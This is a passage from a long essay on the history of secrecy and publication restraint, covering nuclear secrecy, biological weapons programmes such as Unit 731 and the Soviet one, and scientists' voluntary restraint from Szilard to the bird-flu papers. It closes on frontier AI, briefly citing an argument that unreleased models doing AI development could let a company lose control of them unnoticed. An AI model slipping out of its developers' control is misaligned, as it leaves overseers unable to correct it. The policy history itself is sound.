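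Alliances have probably done more than either. In the 1970s the United States threatened to withdraw support from South Korea and Taiwan, and both curtailed their weapons work, though Taiwan later resumed and had to stop again in 1988. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that civilian reactors give a country useful skills but also make a secret weapons project easier to detect and sanctions more painful. Kemp thinks the most promising approach is to reduce leaders' reasons for wanting the bomb, which are fear and the hope of prestige. In a podcast interview reported in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein preferred measures that constrain weapons development to those that keep people ignorant.

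### Short delays and false confidence

Defenders of secrecy can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that delay gives diplomacy more time. A temporary delay becomes permanent if inspectors, a war or a change of government stops the programme before it succeeds. Iraq was still working on its centrifuges when war and inspections ended the effort, so any time it had lost earlier for lack of information may have mattered a great deal. Extra time is more valuable because centrifuge plants are small and hard to find.

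The argument for secrecy is even stronger when applied to terrorist groups. They have no uranium mines or enrichment plants, so their most plausible route is to steal the material. A group that succeeded would be past the strongest barrier, and not knowing how to make a weapon would be one of the few barriers left. The benefit of secrecy here can't be measured, because nobody can count the groups that never tried.

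Critics can answer that secrecy also misled the people who relied on it. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The same confidence that a Soviet bomb was years away had already made the American terms stricter in the 1946 talks on international control. Secrecy had also failed to keep the Manhattan Project from Stalin, who knew about it before Truman did.

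Secrecy causes other problems even when it works. The 1946 Act denied nuclear information to Britain, an ally that built the bomb anyway, and the centrifuge agreement made West Germany look as if it had something to hide. Officials who trust secrecy may also neglect alternatives. In 1960 Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, suggested putting centrifuges in an internationally controlled plant, but his superiors had already decided to support classification.

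### Which secrets were worth keeping

Secrecy about basic science did the least to slow the spread of the bomb. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb wrote a book explaining the science behind the Smyth Report and submitted it in 1946. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, security concerns delayed it until 1948, and officials persuaded the physicists to drop one sensitive topic about weapons. The Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949. American officials also classified research on fusion as a source of energy. When they released it in 1958 and compared results with other countries, a physicist recalls in Inference, the Russians "had more to teach us than we them". The most likely exception is physicists' voluntary silence about fission before 1942, when it was still unclear whether a bomb was possible.

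Keeping *weapon designs* secret probably delayed the Soviet Union little, because it had spies, and delayed France by perhaps a few years. It may hinder groups with stolen nuclear material more. Even this modest benefit seems enough to justify the secrecy, since citizens can judge nuclear policy without knowing how a bomb's parts fit together.

Secrecy about production methods is the kind most likely to have mattered, because making the fissile material is the hardest step. In the 1950s the United States released much of its knowledge of plutonium separation to encourage civilian nuclear power, and India later used the technique for its bomb. Dennis thinks both India and Israel took some of their knowledge from civilian programmes. But these secrets become less valuable as industry improves. Keeping the basic centrifuge secret might have delayed the spread of the bomb by years in 1960, but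 by Kemp's account it would cause almost no delay now, though hiding the most advanced machines may still help.

There is hardly any evidence that secrecy about *policy* slowed the spread of the bomb. Estimates of how many people a war would kill do not help anyone enrich uranium, nor does a committee's advice against building a weapon. Israel's refusal to confirm its arsenal may be an exception, but only a government that has never admitted having a bomb can adopt that policy. The policy secret most useful to a rival was the wartime American decision to build the bomb, and Soviet spies had reported the project to Moscow long before Hiroshima.

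## Biological weapons programmes hidden from the public

Biological weapons programmes can help test whether the findings about nuclear secrecy hold more widely. Several governments have hidden such programmes, and outsiders eventually learned a good deal about two of the largest, Japan's and the Soviet Union's.

### The bargain over Unit 731

From the 1930s until 1945, the Japanese army's Unit 731 developed biological weapons in occupied China and tested them on prisoners. Its main complex, near Harbin, had about 3,000 staff, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Its experiments killed an estimated 3,000 people, and its attacks on Chinese towns killed many more, though nobody knows how many.

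The unit's commander, Ishii Shiro, escaped to Japan with many of his scientists, and American occupation officials wanted their results. *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* (Reed, 2006) describes two top secret memoranda of July 1947 by General Charles Willoughby, head of military intelligence in Tokyo. Willoughby reported that cash, food, gifts and entertainment for the scientists had cost no more than 200,000 yen, "a mere pittance" for twenty years of research. He also complained that budget restrictions would make it harder to get the scientists to talk.

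Immunity was worth much more to the scientists than the money. In August 1947 a committee of American officials concluded that the data mattered more to national security than a trial would, an unusually clear example of national framing. American officials did not prosecute the scientists and kept the evidence from the war crimes tribunal in Tokyo. B.V.A. Röling, the tribunal's last surviving judge, found out in 1981 and called it "a bitter experience".

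Both the experimental results and the bargain itself were kept secret. Keeping the results from other governments could at least be defended as a way to stop the weapons spreading, but hiding the bargain kept little from Moscow. According to Reed, the Soviet prosecutor had given the Americans the main evidence about the unit in 1946. In December 1949 a Soviet court in Khabarovsk convicted twelve Japanese servicemen, and the Soviet government published the trial record in several languages. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, dismissed the trial as communist propaganda. The secrecy kept the tribunal's judges, the Western public and the victims' families uninformed, as one would expect from Weber's account of official secrecy.

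Distrust of the Soviet Union and the silence of former members also helped keep Unit 731 out of public debate. The Khabarovsk record came from the Soviet government, which people in the West had little reason to trust. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that from 1949 that government also falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons around the world, most famously in Korea. In Japan, former members of the unit held senior posts in medicine and kept quiet. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities*, find that scholars in China, Europe and the United States paid the subject little attention before the 1980s.

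The American journalist John Powell revealed the deal in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1981. Powell had faced sedition charges in the 1950s for publishing the Korean accusations, which left his credibility open to attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Memos Say U.S. Hid Japanese War Crime*, the army denied the story for years, then confirmed it after the historian Sheldon Harris obtained formerly top secret documents. Releasing records did not guarantee that people would read them, and when the National Archives published a guide to its records on Japanese war crimes, it described them as underused.

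### Why the United States gave up the weapons

The United States had its own offensive programme, based at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and ended it in 1969 although no treaty required this.

The public controversy began with chemical weapons. In 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah went wrong and killed thousands of sheep, and many people objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Representative Richard McCarthy of New York began asking what American policy was. Even the spending was hard to trace. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, quotes a 1969 complaint that officials had scattered the research money through the defence budget "under uninformative descriptions".

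In May 1969 the White House ordered a review of the whole policy. The review was secret, but outsiders could reach the people conducting it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wrote papers for private circulation. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists them alongside the official memoranda. Vogel's dissertation on secrecy at Fort Detrick credits scientific critics outside the secrecy system with helping to end the research there. On 25 November President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defence. He extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970.

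Historians disagree about how much the public controversy mattered. Jonathan Tucker, who studied the decision in *A Farewell to Germs*, doubts that the sheep deaths explain it, because a chemical agent killed the sheep. In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he finds it more plausible that planners feared poorer countries would copy a cheap weapon and use it to offset the American nuclear arsenal. But the public hardly distinguished between chemical and biological weapons, and the sheep deaths probably helped bring about a review that did distinguish between them.

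The planners' best argument was about protecting an American advantage, but Nixon gave the public a different reason. He warned of global epidemics and said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". Tucker calls the epidemic warning a red herring, because none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person.

A narrow calculation of national interest favoured giving up biological weapons, which counts against the view that framing weapons policy in national terms always produces more weapons. It helped that the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had a much harder case to make. The critics of 1969 also didn't need all the facts. The army did not acknowledge until the 1970s that it had released supposedly harmless microbes over American cities to study how an attack would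 spread.

### The programme that grew after the treaty

The American decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, one of Sears's three cases. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union had refused intrusive inspections, and Western governments thought a ban without them was better than no ban.

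The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while beginning a massive expansion of its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The programme lasted about 65 years and involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Much of the later work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes as "ostensibly civilian". Even Biopreparat's own scientists learned some of the programme's history only through unguarded remarks by military colleagues.

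Soviet leaders apparently did not believe that the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme. American intelligence had encouraged this mistake by spreading false stories of a secret American programme, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg and Zilinskas think the deception may have led to the huge growth of Soviet work on anthrax.

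If they are right, this is some of the best evidence that secrecy can intensify a rivalry as well as result from one. The American programme had ended, but Soviet officials had no inspectors to confirm it, and their spies were telling them otherwise. The evidence is limited, though, because the Soviet programme was already decades old in 1969, and officials who were about to cheat on a treaty themselves may have needed little persuading that the other side would too.

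### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The secret police took doctors' records and ordered the doctors to keep silent, according to a New York Times story in the NZ Herald. Witnesses put the death toll at about 105, and one article mentioned as many as a thousand. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* concludes that the true number is unknown because the police reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

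American intelligence agencies suspected that anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. They were right, but several leading American scientists believed the Soviet account. According to the National Security Archive, this was partly because the same agencies had accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins, called "yellow rain", for use in Asia, a charge that turned out to be unsubstantiated. Meselson had helped to investigate that charge, so he had grounds for doubting the one about anthrax. Foreigners also could not visit Sverdlovsk to settle the matter. As late as April 1988, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988) reported to the CIA's leadership on a public meeting about the incident.

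Soviet secrecy caused most of this confusion, but American secrecy added to it. US intelligence agencies could not publish much of their evidence, so outsiders had to judge the accusation by the US government's track record. Many of the intelligence documents were hard to obtain until Wampler and Blanton (2001) posted them in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*.

Local pathologists had meanwhile saved autopsy samples, which outside experts later examined, as Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* recounts. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had run a large biological weapons programme. Meselson took a team to the city that year. Meselson and colleagues (1994) reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern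 edge of the city. Farm animals had died further south along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak, a match that bad meat would not explain.

Meselson's team, like the researchers who collected baby teeth in St. Louis, did not need secret documents. But the team could begin its work only thirteen years after the deaths, once the Soviet Union had collapsed.

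### Defectors and quiet diplomacy

Western governments depended on defectors to learn the size of the Soviet programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described an effort far larger than British and American analysts had imagined. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, reached the United States in 1992.

After Pasechnik's defection, the British and American governments protested privately to Mikhail Gorbachev about the violation. For a time, they did not tell their own citizens, and the Soviet public did not know either. Soviet documents that Hoffman (2010) published show the Kremlin's leaders debating how to handle the cover-up while they rebuffed the protests.

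Western leaders had respectable reasons for discretion. They did not want to weaken Gorbachev or wreck the arms talks, and private pressure did get Western experts into several Soviet institutes in January 1991. But it did not uncover the whole truth, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, outsiders still could not enter the programme's most important facilities in 2012.

### What British officials could know

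Secrecy also affected what governments knew about their own programmes. Every state biological and chemical warfare programme operated in great secrecy. In *Secrecy and science*, the sociologist Brian Balmer examines British research in the field. He argues that classification determines who may talk to whom, and so affects what anyone finds out as well as hiding what is already known.

One of Balmer's cases dates from September 1952, when a fishing trawler, the *Carella*, sailed through a cloud of plague bacteria during a British trial off the Scottish coast. Warning the crew would have revealed the trial, so officials did not tell them about the risk and listened to the radio for calls for medical help. None came. Balmer describes how the officials turned the accident into a kind of experiment, but they missed most of what they might have learned because nobody could examine the men without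 telling them why.

Britain had little reliable intelligence on Soviet biological weapons in the early Cold War, so its advisers judged what an enemy might do partly from what British research suggested was possible. If Britain had been less secretive, more scientists might have questioned these guesses, but they could not have supplied the missing intelligence, because Soviet secrecy was the main obstacle to getting it.

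### Defence that looks like offence

Defensive research raises a harder problem. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 4 September 2001) revealed several secret American projects that copied the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. In one, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed biological bomb after failing to buy a real one. The Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that the model lacked a fuse and other parts needed for a working weapon.

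The White House acknowledged the research the same day and called it purely defensive, according to RFE/RL (2001). This was probably true. But the treaty allows work with dangerous microbes for protective purposes, and outsiders cannot easily tell what the purpose is. A laboratory that makes a small amount of a microbe to test a vaccine looks much like one that makes it to test a weapon. Some critics thought the bomb model broke the treaty whatever its purpose, because the ban on delivery devices has no explicit exception for defence.

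The timing made suspicion worse, because weeks earlier the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty. A Pentagon spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, denied any connection with the secret projects, but also said that the protocol would "make it very hard to do biodefense". One headline collected by the Acronym Institute (2001) is about Russian worry over an American plan to produce anthrax for defensive research. Russians had reason to worry, since their own government had hidden an offensive programme behind civilian institutes, and Americans would hardly have accepted the same assurance from Moscow.

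Officials can reply that publishing the results of such research would help attackers. A study that finds a gap in a country's defences shows an enemy where to attack, and the gap may take years to close. Bostrom's attention hazard also applies, because a government that spends heavily on one threat suggests to others that the threat is practical. This is a strong argument for hiding the results, but a much weaker one for hiding that a project exists, which laboratory runs it and what rules it follows. Treaty members already exchange yearly declarations about their defensive research, and a government could declare a project, or let foreign experts visit, without publishing its findings.

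Secrecy also gives little protection against insiders. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001, and the FBI eventually blamed a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. He died before he could be tried, and some scientists still doubt the FBI's conclusion.

### How biology differs from the bomb

A biological weapons programme can fit into small buildings and use equipment that vaccine makers routinely buy. Such programmes have no equivalent of enriched uranium or of the inspectors who track it. On 7 December 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told members of the Biological Weapons Convention that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A working group has been discussing verification, among other subjects, and is due to report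 to the treaty's next review conference.

These differences strengthen the case for technical secrecy. If materials are easy to get, knowledge makes up more of the barrier, and keeping a dangerous method secret may protect people more than keeping a bomb design secret does. But a recipe is not enough to make a biological weapon, and tacit knowledge seems to matter here as well. According to *Britain and Biological Warfare*, a review of an earlier book by Balmer, biological weapons programmes have needed huge resources, and the British one did not necessarily succeed even with them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the 1990s failed.

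The same differences make secrecy about whole programmes more harmful for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. A hidden biological laboratory may be at risk of exposure only from defectors, whereas satellites, suppliers or inspectors might reveal a uranium plant. Rival states know this, so a government without a biological weapons programme has more to gain from showing that it has none.

Classification also covers less of the relevant knowledge in biology than in nuclear weapons research. Universities and companies do most biological research, and no law automatically classifies their findings, so scientists themselves often have to decide whether to publish a dangerous result.

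## Scientists who chose not to publish

Publication restraint is a decision by scientists or journals to withhold or delay a result when no law requires it. Its supporters hope it can slow the spread of dangerous knowledge without giving a government control over that knowledge. Physicists began the best-known attempt in 1939, when American officials had no interest in censoring them.

### Szilard's appeal

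Leo Szilard, who later petitioned Truman about the bomb, began worrying about nuclear explosions in 1933. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that Britain's leading physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

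After German chemists discovered fission at the end of 1938, physicists knew that a chain reaction was possible only if a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, who was investigating this at Columbia University in New York, to keep his results secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed to hold back their results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

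The Columbia group had found the same thing. German troops had just marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi's colleagues outvoted him, and he reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. At the end of March Szilard and his friends cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them until it was clear that printing them would do no harm. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

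Joliot refused to withhold his results. He believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed credit for discoveries to attract money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would comply, since as far as he knew the only people behind the plan were two refugees loosely attached to Columbia's physics department. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and the Columbia group gave up on secrecy and published too.

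### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In April 1940 an admiral attending the government's uranium committee suggested that physicists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded a Princeton physicist, Louis Turner, to delay one about the element later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published a related discovery without having seen the connection, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

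Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. A group of physicists read the papers by post, released the harmless ones and held back the rest, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks the group controlled all American publication on fission. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but the German army was now overrunning France.

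*Self-Governance in Science* concludes that scientists can govern themselves even when their government is indifferent, though Maurer thinks they only just managed it. He gives much of the credit to the journals. Nearly all American nuclear physics papers went through the *Physical Review*, and its editors could take an unpopular stand more easily than a working physicist could. Newspapers had speculated about uranium explosions since early 1939, but the public had no part in any of this, and nobody outside physics reviewed the committee's choices.

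### Did the silence mislead Germany?

The most famous withheld result concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but Columbia's senior physicist, George Pegram, took Szilard's side.

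In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher figure. German researchers gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought it conceivable that publishing Fermi's figure would have changed the course of the war, and Maurer says the embargo explains much of why Germany never built a working reactor.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, make a good case against this story. By their calculations, Bothe's graphite contained roughly two to five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the kinds Fermi tested, so Bothe was right that it would not work. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found boron in it within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but thought it practically impossible to produce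 purer carbon. Germany was short of coke even for steelmaking. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania and gave the work the highest wartime priority.

Fermi's figure would not have been new to the Germans, because Werner Heisenberg had predicted the same value in 1939. Park and colleagues think Fermi reached it in 1940 through errors in his experiment. Reading Fermi's result might have led Bothe to suspect impurities a few months before Hanle found them, and perhaps sustained German interest in graphite for longer, but it would not have given the Germans the pure carbon they needed. The physicists' restraint therefore probably achieved much less than people generally believe.

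The reputation still matters because people cite the episode as a precedent. Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays on AI, says that physicists imposed secrecy "just in time" and argues that American AI companies should guard their research far more closely.

### Noticing the gap

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for work on fission and found that the British, Americans and Germans had published none for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded from this silence that they were working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

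Flerov was right about the Americans and British, but the physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, thought it unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference. Spies had given Moscow better evidence. Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that a British report judging a bomb feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Soviet officials did nothing at first, partly because the secret police chief suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after intelligence about German work had also arrived.

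Some important papers had already been published before scientists began withholding their work. Peierls had wondered whether to publish one on how to calculate the amount of uranium needed for an explosion, but he went ahead. Holloway describes how two Soviet physicists built on it in their own calculations.

### Asilomar

In 1974 molecular biologists asked each other to stop certain experiments, which goes further than withholding the results. They had learned to join DNA from different species, creating what is called recombinant DNA, and some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In July a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter calling for a pause until scientists could assess the danger. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,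 1973-1980*.

The organisers then held a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. All were invited. On the last day, an overwhelming majority agreed by show of hands that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk of each experiment. Scientists had stopped for about seven months, and they then worked under safety rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned into formal guidelines in 1976.

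Reporters heard the meeting's debates, and the organisers wanted its conclusions published as quickly as possible. But they also recommended that nobody be allowed to copy or distribute the tape recordings, because they had promised participants that the tapes were only for the archive.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, which quotes him, argues that the people who stood to gain most from permissive rules defined the problem as laboratory accidents and explicitly excluded biosecurity and ethics from the agenda. The claim about ethics is overstated, since Berg and colleagues list ethical and legal concerns as one of the conference's five subjects. The criticism about biosecurity is stronger, because the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological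 weapons programme at the time, and safer laboratories could not protect against a government that wanted to cause disease.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The next dispute was about codes, and this time the government, rather than the scientists, wanted restraint. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had almost no competition from universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. Three researchers at MIT soon found a practical way to implement it.

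In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its members might break arms export laws by discussing cryptography research at international meetings. The agency said he had acted on his own. When the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman spoke at a conference that October, he presented his students' results himself because the university's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student.

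In 1978 the NSA obtained patent secrecy orders against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and a group of inventors in Seattle. Both orders caused an outcry, and officials withdrew them within months. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. A committee convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, proposed one in February 1981. Researchers could send papers to the agency before publication, and the agency could ask for changes, but nobody had to submit a paper or accept the advice. Davida, a committee member, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would restrict academic freedom without good reason.

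Only some cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA for review. The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in 1989, after the agency objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox. Xerox withheld the paper, but a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who put it on the internet.

The scheme's benefit is hard to judge because the agency could not explain which foreign codes it feared losing the ability to read. British government cryptographers had worked out the main methods of public-key cryptography by 1974 and kept them secret until 1997, but academics rediscovered them within a few years. The open work now protects bank payments and private messages. The NSA was defending an American intelligence advantage, not the survival of humanity, so this case offers little guidance on how scientists should treat a threat to the whole species.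 It does show that a security agency may ask for restraint when the public would gain more from publication.

### Open or classified

A wider dispute followed over whether Soviet agents were collecting American university research. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that universities accounted for very little of the damaging leakage and recommended leaving nearly all of their research open.

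President Reagan largely agreed. In September 1985 he signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, the government is to control such research by classifying it when national security requires, and otherwise to leave the results unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The directive exempts restrictions that Congress has written into law, so born-secret nuclear information stayed secret.

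The directive protected scientists from a vague middle category of research that was neither secret nor free, and it made officials take responsibility for a decision to censor. But when openly funded research produced something alarming, officials could only classify it, if the law allowed, or ask the scientists for help.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on whether H5N1 bird flu could become contagious among mammals. The virus was known to have infected fewer than 600 people, but more than half of them had died. Both teams had produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

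The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the American government, read the papers and in December 2011 unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never made such a recommendation before and had no power to enforce it, but both journals and both teams waited. In January leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment and eventually extended it to a year.

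The plan was to give the missing details to health officials and scientists who needed them, but officials could not find a workable way to do this. Countries with outbreaks wanted the information, hundreds of people might have had a good reason to see it, and American export and freedom of information laws hindered sharing it. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu specialists, favoured publishing in full after a delay.

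The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Members who had changed their minds said the new drafts explained the dangers more clearly, showed that they were smaller in some respects, and explained better how the findings could help scientists watch for a pandemic. One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

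The delay lasted about six months and led to clearer papers and a new American policy on reviewing risky research before it starts, but it didn't keep the methods secret. The public could follow nearly the whole argument. Newspapers reported what the teams had achieved, the board published its reasons, and people who knew none of the withheld details could still debate whether anyone should do such experiments. The episode came closer than most nuclear secrecy to separating the facts citizens need from those an attacker needs.

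### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the danger of creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, which differ like left and right gloves. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the reversed forms. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought doing so would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. But immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and so might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In the worst case, it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants around the world.

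The group included scientists who had been working towards mirror cells. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so, unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. It published a technical report of about 300 pages explaining why, and later held public meetings on the point at which research towards mirror bacteria should stop.

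A public warning can increase risk by drawing attention to a dangerous idea, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard. The group is betting that openness is safer while nobody can make mirror bacteria. Its timing avoids the trap that Rendall described for nuclear weapons, because no army and few careers depend on mirror bacteria. Some chemists worry that a ban will extend to mirror-image molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs. The group did not want to stop work on those molecules. Nobody yet knows whether scientists will comply, because they have had little chance to do otherwise.

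### American rules since 2025

The American government has also moved from reviewing papers to reviewing experiments. A policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025 would have required universities and funding agencies to assess certain work on dangerous microbes and toxins before it began. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace the policy within 120 days. He also ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make a microbe or toxin more harmful, at least until the new policy was ready.

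An institution that breaks the order's rules can lose federal research money for up to five years, a stronger penalty than any voluntary scheme has. The order also calls for a public source of information about the projects it covers, including those that officials stop. But officials missed the September deadline for a new policy, and in the meantime the NIH suspended dozens of projects. Scientists disputed some of the suspensions, including those of tuberculosis studies. The rules largely did not cover researchers who use only private money, although the order asked for a plan to cover them.

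### How restraint compares with classification

Scientists can begin withholding research before their government pays attention to it. Breit organised American physicists to do so within weeks, at a time when officials had declined to act. But Szilard had by then been urging this for more than a year, and it took a war to persuade his colleagues.

Voluntary restraint can also cross borders. An American official could not have classified a paper that Fouchier wrote in Rotterdam, but *Science* could decline to print it. The same flexibility makes restraint fragile. Joliot's refusal ended the first fission embargo, though he broke no promise and faced no penalty. Some people, such as Fuchs, have passed on classified information, but the threat of prison deters most. In 1940, journals came closest to enforcing restraint, but they have less power now that any scientist can post a paper online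 without an editor's consent.

Scientists have reversed their own decisions to withhold research much more easily than governments have reversed official secrecy. The bird flu board changed its advice in about three months, while the Joint Chiefs' estimate of deaths in a war over Berlin stayed secret for fifty years. Breit's promise to publish withheld papers later also gave physicists a reason to cooperate. Neither scientists nor governments can undo a mistaken decision to publish, because a published result can't be made secret again.

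The case for preferring scientists' voluntary restraint to official secrecy is weakest on accountability. A citizen can request a classified document and appeal a refusal, though the process may be slow. Nobody has a similar right to see a paper that a private, self-selected group of scientists has agreed to withhold, or even to learn that it exists, so such a group can shut out the public as thoroughly as officials do. The scientists may also have a stake in the outcome, as the biologists at Asilomar did in continuing their research and flu researchers did in publishing theirs.

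Scientists who hold back their work are less likely to shut the public out of the decision when they announce what they are holding back and why. In the summer of 1976, after the biologists' dispute had become public, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT. The city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating oil business, who spent more than 100 hours on the evidence and questioned scientists from both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead, with a few more safeguards than the federal guidelines required. A board like this could not have considered whether to withhold Fermi's measurement, because its members would not have known about the decision.

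## Secrecy around frontier AI

Private companies build nearly all frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. These companies keep much of what they know from competitors, thieves and the public without government orders to do so. Since June 2026, the US government has also had a policy of testing these models by a classified procedure, so a fact about a dangerous model may be a company secret, a state secret or both.

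### What companies keep to themselves

Companies test and use new models internally before they release them. Outsiders can test a released model, as chemists in the 1950s could measure fallout in milk, but they have no access to an unreleased one. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this lack of access becomes dangerous once models do much of the work of developing their successors. A company could then get far ahead of others without anyone outside noticing, and too few people would be watching for signs that it was losing control of its models.

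Unreleased models have produced knowledge that their makers considered too dangerous to publish. In 2026, researchers at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI used such models to find weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

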